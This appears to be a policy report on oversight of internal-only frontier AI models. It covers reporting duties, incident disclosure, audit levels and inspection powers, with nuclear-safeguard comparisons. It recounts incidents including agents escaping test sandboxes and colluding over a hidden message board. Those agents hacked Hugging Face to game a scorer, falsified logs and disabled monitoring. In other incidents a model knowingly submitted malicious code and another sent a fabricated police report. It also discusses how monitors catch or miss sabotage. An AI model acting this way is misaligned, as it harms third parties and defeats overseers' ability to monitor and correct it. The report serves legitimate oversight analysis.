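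Developers would have to report on any internal model that posed a higher risk than anything they had released. The risk might be higher because the model was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or had gone through a new kind of training that made misalignment harder to rule out. If a change undermined the existing safety case, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months, and the report could be short if little had changed.

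Under the two-week rule, the regulator would have had a report on Mythos Preview by 10 March, two weeks after Anthropic's staff first had the model on 24 February and four weeks before the public announcement. Under a fixed schedule with reports due at the end of each quarter, it would have waited until 31 March.

To prevent one-sided reports, the proposal would also require developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they had left out any recommended evidence. Its standard for acceptable risk is more questionable. A developer would have to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, so the standard would get easier to meet if public models became more dangerous, even if internal use became no safer.

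### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses a coding model every day but doesn't plan to release it. The table shows what the developer's quarterly report might contain if it followed both proposals. The figures are invented.

| Subject | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It has been in wide internal use since August and is better than the company's public models at long coding tasks | Benchmark scores; it completes 60% of a sample of the company's real coding tasks, compared with 45% for the best public model |
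| Its work | It writes and tests code, including training code, and often works for hours without human steering | The systems it can change, its permissions, and its share of internal computing |
| Human review | Experts reviewed 70% of its changes to training systems | They reviewed 7,000 of 10,000 changes; how they did so, which kinds they skipped, and the defects they found |
| Behaviour | What the company monitors for, how it responds, and whether it found anything serious | Flagged cases, and results of tests in which the model seemed to have an unwatched chance to misbehave |
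| Monitoring | An automated monitor covers all sessions, and staff tested it this quarter | It caught 88 of 100 planted acts of sabotage; its false alarms and unfixed weaknesses |
| Insiders | The company limits access by role | A separate annex: 900 people can use the model, 60 can train it further and 12 can copy its weights; vetting and security violations |
| Conclusion | The company's judgement of the risk, the best argument against it, and reasons for any redactions | The full safety case, with the prompts, software and scoring rules behind each test |

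The confidential version lets officials question the company's conclusion. For example, catching 88 of 100 planted cases of sabotage is consistent with a true catch rate of about 80% to 93%, if the cases are a fair sample. They may not be, because staff can plant only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of. An official could ask which 12 cases the monitor missed and whether they had anything in common.

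The public version allows a rougher check, mainly by comparing quarters. Suppose that in the next quarter the model makes 20,000 changes and experts review 50% of them. The published share has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the number of unreviewed changes has more than tripled, from 3,000 to 10,000. Readers would learn of the increase only if the company also published the total number of changes, which it might refuse to do because the total reveals how fast the company is working.

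If, halfway through the quarter, the company let the model start training runs by itself, it would probably have to revise the safety case within 14 days. A developer in California or New York could comply with the law without giving anyone most of this detail.

### Secrets, rivals and reasons not to look

Developers could reasonably object that reports would help attackers as well as competitors. A dishonest employee could use a list of what a monitor checks for to avoid detection, and Maheshwari and colleagues note that a misbehaving AI system might obtain the list too. Dividing the report in two solves much of this problem. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish alignment methods, which shape a model's behaviour and are generally safe to describe, from the safeguards that catch violations.

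The confidential copies would still attract hackers, as government testers' records would. California must protect these reports from intruders and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee good security. Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's offices and leave them there.

The worry that disclosure could prompt rivals to speed up is harder to answer. If a company reported that it had suddenly moved much of its computing to internal AI research, competitors might do the same. Where publishing such figures could encourage a race, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them only to regulators or trusted evaluators. The public would then lose the information about the pace of progress that a release would have provided. Publishing the figures after a delay would preserve some of that information, though it would be less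 useful by then. Companies already publish some information of this kind when it suits them. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

Reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer tests its monitor and finds that it misses 12% of sabotage, it has to report an awkward result that it could have avoided by not running the test. Confidentiality reduces the embarrassment but not the fear of what a regulator might do. The rule that developers explain missing evidence is a better answer, because a company that hadn't tested its monitor would have to say so and give a reason. The state laws' wording, "any assessment", doesn't require that explanation.

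Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse existing evaluations. They concede that frequent updates might lead companies to rush, which is a reason to reserve the 14-day deadline for changes that affect the safety case.

### What self-reporting can't recover

A company can report only what it knows. Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters. If it had reported on the filters every three months during that gap, at least three reports would have been wrong, even if the company had written them honestly.

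Companies may also have reasons to mislead. Charnock and colleagues think these reasons are weak, because published claims leave a record that regulators can use if the claims prove false. But someone has to discover the falsehood, and with an internal-only model that would probably have to be an employee or an outside evaluator.

Self-reporting is most useful for information that only the developer has, such as a model's permissions, the work it does and how closely staff review it. It could also give a fair picture of the pace of progress if companies used the same measures every quarter. Reports of capabilities are less reliable, because officials can't tell from a summary whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

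A developer can report how its own staff attacked the model, but this doesn't show what determined outsiders would find. It can list only the incidents it has noticed. No report can show how the model would behave with millions of ordinary users, because nobody has that information. Outside researchers can't check the findings from the public version of a report. Officials who receive the confidential version can't either, unless they can test the model, examine the original records or question staff.

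## How would outsiders learn of an incident inside a developer, and could they reconstruct it?

An incident may be months old by the time it appears in a quarterly report. Before the public can understand what went wrong, the incident has to be detected, reported to the people affected or the authorities, and investigated. Any of these steps can fail even when the others go well. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example, because both companies published timelines and outside investigators examined many of the agents' records.

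### Who knew what, and when

The attack began with a test of models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online. It attributes most of the attack to an internal-only research model that few employees used and that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and the details of Hugging Face's announcement come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

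| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced unusual activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service, and OpenAI took it offline |
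| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose; it had already told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face |
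| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen signs of trouble three times before the attack. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Without Hugging Face's help, OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify its own agents as the attackers. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, no other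 company would have had matching evidence.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI confirmed its role about ten days after the intrusion. OpenAI says it didn't know of its role for nearly all of that time. A rule requiring prompt notification would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also recognised the problem sooner.

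Outsiders still lacked basic facts after the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the reported length of the attack and the description of the datasets involved. An early notice is useful even if parts of it are wrong, provided the company keeps updating it.

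Disclosure was much slower in the Australian Medicare case. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The access involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was discovered only in August, and the government heard about it in September. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only the delay between August and September.

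### What the outside investigators found

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, including two return visits that changed their report a great deal. OpenAI initially gave them records from about 285 agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 records, some of which they already had.

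They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had been given hacking tasks that were mistakenly impossible to solve, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated work in turn. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

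The investigators relied on AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 records, most of them very long, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another summarized a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using a competitor's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process its confidential records.

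Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The investigators found no successful attempt to delete messages, but couldn't rule one out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board.

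The investigators' agreed scope excluded the earlier message boards in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its response. The evidence for when OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs therefore comes mostly from the company, although CrowdStrike, a security firm it had hired, helped validate key findings.

In July, METR had published a list of what such an inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigators at OpenAI spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the attack. OpenAI also redacted some information about training, so the public learned much more about what the agents did than about how training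 had led them to do it.

### Incidents at Anthropic

Preparing for an outside investigation can uncover incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the activity. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

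While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no other cases as severe.

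Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, but METR's *Updates* page listed no report on these incidents by 23 November. METR's November report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes.

In a different incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The institute found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and continued anyway.

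The institute could rerun the model to test whether the behaviour would recur, which the investigators at OpenAI couldn't do with the main model. But the institute was examining an accident in its own test. It acknowledged that it hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, which may have contributed to the accident. According to OpenAI, the institute discovered the incident on 28 July but didn't tell the company about GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in it until 3 August.

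### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all require developers to report some incidents to officials, but none requires a public announcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception of the developer by a model | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
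| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | First report in 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
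| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised annual information | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |

Suppose an internal agent disables its monitor, copies itself to a company computer it has no permission to use, and runs there for two days before an engineer deletes it. Nobody outside the company is affected. In California, the developer would have to report this only under the deception category. That category applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report if the agent disabled the monitor openly, or if the developer decided that the risk hadn't risen materially.

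The European definition depends on harm, so it fits this example poorly. The Code's five-day deadline does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. It is much less clear whether the deadline would apply if the copy stayed on the company's own computers.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint refers to OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is uncertain whether the law required OpenAI to report this.

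The events of 5 July show why the definition matters. By then agents had taken over an internal service but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report what it discovered that day, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July and a five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. An early report wouldn't have stopped the attack by itself, but officials could have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests.

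SB 53 also makes large developers describe how they identify critical incidents, but it sets no standard for how thoroughly they must look.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office claims that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. No court has ruled on the allegations.

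The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The count may therefore include minor events, but it suggests outsiders had heard about only a small part of what OpenAI knew. Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

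OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the safeguards OpenAI had strengthened and the technical and independent reports it had published. Those reports gave the public far more detail than the laws require, but they covered only one incident.

California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from unlawful conduct and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court order requiring monitoring and secure testing environments. A trial could make internal records public, but probably long after the models in question were obsolete.

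### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of such events from pilots, air-traffic controllers and others, removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person responsible reported it within ten days.

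A similar system for AI could have covered all three of OpenAI's early warnings. It could also reveal faults that affect several developers. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, ran a misconfigured test environment that let both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reach the internet. If someone had noticed and shared Anthropic's January incident at the time, other customers could have checked their own tests months earlier. The EU Code calls for data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident, which is too late for this kind of early warning.

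Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed some minor incidents. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness account of an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. The police system marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police on 8 October and published the case the next day. It decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

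Copying the aviation system would be difficult. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but only a few companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had reported an incident. Developers would also need a severity threshold, since Anthropic's scan alone flagged millions of records. Designing legal protection is harder still. Bonta's use of OpenAI's 80 self-reported cases may make other companies less candid, but blanket immunity would protect a company that kept ignoring the same danger. A compromise would protect prompt reports of accidental failures and exclude cases where a company hid evidence or failed to act on earlier warnings.

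### An independent investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents independently of the aviation regulator. It can demand evidence, and manufacturers' experts help under its direction. It looks for the probable cause and recommends improvements without deciding who is legally liable. Its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

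An equivalent body for AI could choose its own questions and publish its findings without a developer's approval. In the Hugging Face case, it could have examined the warnings in May and June, how training had shaped the main model, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing. METR suggests starting with narrower inquiries that establish basic facts quickly, which would suit a body with few investigators.

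AI incidents pose problems that air crashes don't. Agents can alter the records of their own behaviour, whereas a flight recorder is built to survive a crash. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Investigators also need a working copy of the model, but a developer responding to an attack has good reason to shut the model down. The developer could keep an encrypted copy and let investigators run it in isolation, though OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to isolate a model.

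Outside investigators would also need a great deal of computing. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI in six days. A public investigator that depended on the developer for computing and on its models for analysis would share some of an invited investigator's weaknesses.

Even a well-funded investigator can't begin without learning that an incident happened. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent that disables its monitor inside a company may leave evidence that only the company can see. Unless the developer or an employee reports the incident, the investigator would need the power to inspect the company's records without a report.

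## Who could inspect a developer without its consent?

Outside tests, embedded evaluators and most government testing depend on the developer's cooperation, but a developer cannot legally refuse an inspector who has a right to inspect. Lawmakers use words such as "audit" and "evaluation" for powers of very different strength. These powers differ in who holds them, what triggers an inspection, what the inspector can access, and what happens if the developer refuses.

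Prosecutors and courts already have some power to inspect a developer without its consent. For example, California can seek OpenAI's internal records through its lawsuit. But they can usually use this power only after someone suspects a violation, and outsiders may have no reason to suspect one when a model is used only inside its developer.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the broadest right so far to inspect AI developers, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert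 from the Act's scientific panel. Article 93 lets the Commission demand remedies, and in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when evaluating a model, demand source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. OpenAI's embedded assessors have much less access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps their test questions private. It may appoint outside experts, and must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but doesn't choose one.

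The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline, so the developer always has notice. Articles 91 and 92 give it no power to arrive unannounced or to make employees answer questions.

A developer that refuses access faces a fine under the EU AI Act, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Act caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but that would do little about a model the developer never meant to sell.

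### What has the Commission done so far?

By May 2026, before these powers applied, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 29 August the AI Office issued its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another about copyright and training data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

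On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, it wanted to know how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. The companies had filed incident reports, but she said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also told reporters that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. An evaluation under Article 92 might solve that problem, whereas more requests for documents won't.

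Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information in late November. He also reports an open letter urging the Commission to move on to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments. Three months is early to expect a fine, but the specific questions came almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

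The Commission may also face a challenge to its authority. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin reports lawyers' view that a research exemption excludes testing. An internal-only research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so if the lawyers are right, the Commission may lack the power to examine the model it most needs to. It has a firmer basis for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

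### Audits in American law

American lawmakers have mostly turned to private auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so an audit wouldn't have to wait for a release or an incident. How close this comes to an inspection right depends on who picks the auditor, which records the auditor can demand and what the penalty is for refusing. A year is also long compared with the time between releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, or about three between audits.

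California's SB 813, in its early form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, but developers would have chosen whether to seek certification. Another California bill, AB 1405, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not itself give auditors the power to enter a company.

The FRONTIER Act, which six members of Congress from both parties introduced in July 2026, would make outside assessment compulsory for the biggest developers. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, lists the thresholds for a "very large" developer as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says such a developer would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessments of its governance, monitoring and safeguards. The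 word "retain" suggests that the developer would choose its own verifier. However, the government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, which gives verifiers a reason to resist pressure from a client, provided somebody discovers the poor work.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend both the development and deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Unlike a ban on sales, such an order could stop internal work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that championed this system of verifiers, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

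The FRONTIER Act would override new state auditing requirements, possibly including those in Illinois. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

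The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives no one the right to inspect a developer without its consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor has access because the company promised it, and the accord sets no legal penalty if the company refuses.

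### Levels of assurance

Even a compulsory audit can be shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to examine whole companies. The aim is to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads people to the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might rightly approve a public chatbot without examining an internal model that has wider permissions.

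They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which adds to the evidence required at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; chains of thought; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
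| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to internals; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; safety-related internal messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
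| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay.

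How much assurance an audit provides is separate from whether the developer consents to it. A law could compel an AAL-1 audit that would miss a hidden model, and a company could volunteer for an AAL-3 audit and later withdraw. Brundage and colleagues want to encourage audits through government purchasing and insurance, which may be enough at the lower levels. But AAL-3 is meant to catch companies that conceal things, and those companies are the least likely to volunteer.

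### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, observe tests and read the operator's records of faults. Specialists visit to examine particular systems.

The plant must give inspectors an office and the same access as its regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector who is already on site can therefore still show up unannounced in any part of the plant.

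The NRC employs the inspectors, moves them between sites so they don't become too close to the operator, and publishes most of their safety findings. Operators cover much of the cost through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors. They also can't practically refuse entry, because the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been at the plant while the damage grew. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million in a case over false statements to the commission. To catch the damage, the inspectors also needed to recognise the warning signs and test what the operator told them.

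### International nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors count items, weigh them and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

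The basic calculation is simple:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a store begins with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and sends out 15 kg, it should hold 105 kg. If inspectors find 104 kg, they need an explanation for the missing kilogram. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it decides how often to inspect partly by how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

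Measurement errors limit this method at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, ten times the quantity the agency worries about. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design.

Counting declared material can't reveal a secret site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a hidden nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was checking its declared material. Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which can expose hidden nuclear work because its traces are hard to remove completely.

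If a country refuses an inspection, the IAEA can't force it to comply. The agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, but this doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 1992, samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The next year, North Korea refused a special inspection to resolve the discrepancy, and in 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

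### What has no counterpart in software?

| What nuclear inspectors rely on | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Material they can count | AI chips and the computing they do | Chips don't show the purpose of the computing |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident logs and digital fingerprints of model files | An agent with enough access might alter logs, and fingerprints cover only the files inspectors know about |
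| Traces that are hard to remove | Backups, network records and electricity use | Staff can delete a model or change its permissions in seconds |
| A known dangerous quantity | A threshold for training computation | A smaller model may be dangerous, and training methods improve |
| Presence at a plant that changes slowly | An inspector with employee-level access | Models change often and may run in several data centres |

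The biggest difference is that stealing plutonium reduces the amount in the store, whereas an inspector would still find a model's original weights in place after someone had copied them.

Counting chips avoids this problem but has the same weakness as counting plutonium at a large plant. Suppose a developer has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and can't account for 2% of them. Those 20,000 chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in California's law, in about 145 days. Removing an existing model's safeguards through further training would take far fewer operations.

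A digital fingerprint can show that the model file an inspector tested last month is identical to the one in use today, which is much harder to establish for a physical machine. Inspectors can also do some of their work remotely. Unannounced visits would still be useful, but only if the developer's logs preserved a record of what its AI agents had been doing before the inspector arrived.

### Cost, staff, secrets and paperwork

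Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, an audit costing $5 million a year would add 0.15% to that spending. The estimates may be low, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days. Even at ten times the price, an audit would add only 1.5%.

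Delay may be a bigger problem for developers. Gomez and colleagues, who studied internal audits, found that checks on models are the most disruptive, because they can hold up releases, and that their findings go out of date fastest. Checks on governance are less disruptive, and their findings stay valid for longer. Inspectors could therefore automate frequent checks on models and review governance less often.

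Finding enough inspectors is harder. The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and they also have to advise on other parts of the Act. Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator with ten permanent staff, plus specialists, could station two people at each of the five largest. It would have to pay them enough to keep the companies from hiring them away. If a mandate took effect before there were enough competent auditors, weak ones would end up doing some of the work, so Illinois' later start has some merit.

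Developers can reasonably worry about their secrets, but they already share confidential information with financial auditors. The IAEA lets countries cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they need to. Inspectors of AI models could similarly examine weights and training records on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments that hide the tests from the developer and the model from the tester. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though only with small systems that weren't in production.

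Even with these precautions, governments' demands can conflict. Export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, so a European government could demand access that US law forbids an American developer to give. Inspection by a US agency, with an agreement to share some findings, would avoid part of this problem.

A developer could also satisfy a compulsory audit on paper by employing people to complete every form while its engineers ignored the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, inspectors should repeat some of the company's tests, plant examples of sabotage to see whether its monitor catches them, and choose which agents' records to read. They also need freedom to pursue unexpected findings, which a fixed checklist would discourage.

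### What compulsion adds

Compulsory inspection would help most in investigating incidents and in learning facts that releasing a model never revealed, such as training methods, agents' permissions and monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave investigators records that it had selected. An inspector with a legal right to the full logs could set the search terms and look for incidents the company had missed or decided not to report, although the logs wouldn't show events that nobody recorded.

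An inspection right would also improve evidence about capabilities and the pace of progress. A developer couldn't submit its second-best model for testing and withhold its strongest. Regulators could collect the same figures on computing and research automation from every major developer, including any that would have withdrawn from a voluntary assessment. Inspectors could test internal safeguards under conditions they chose, but they couldn't reproduce the range of attacks and ordinary uses that follow a model's release.

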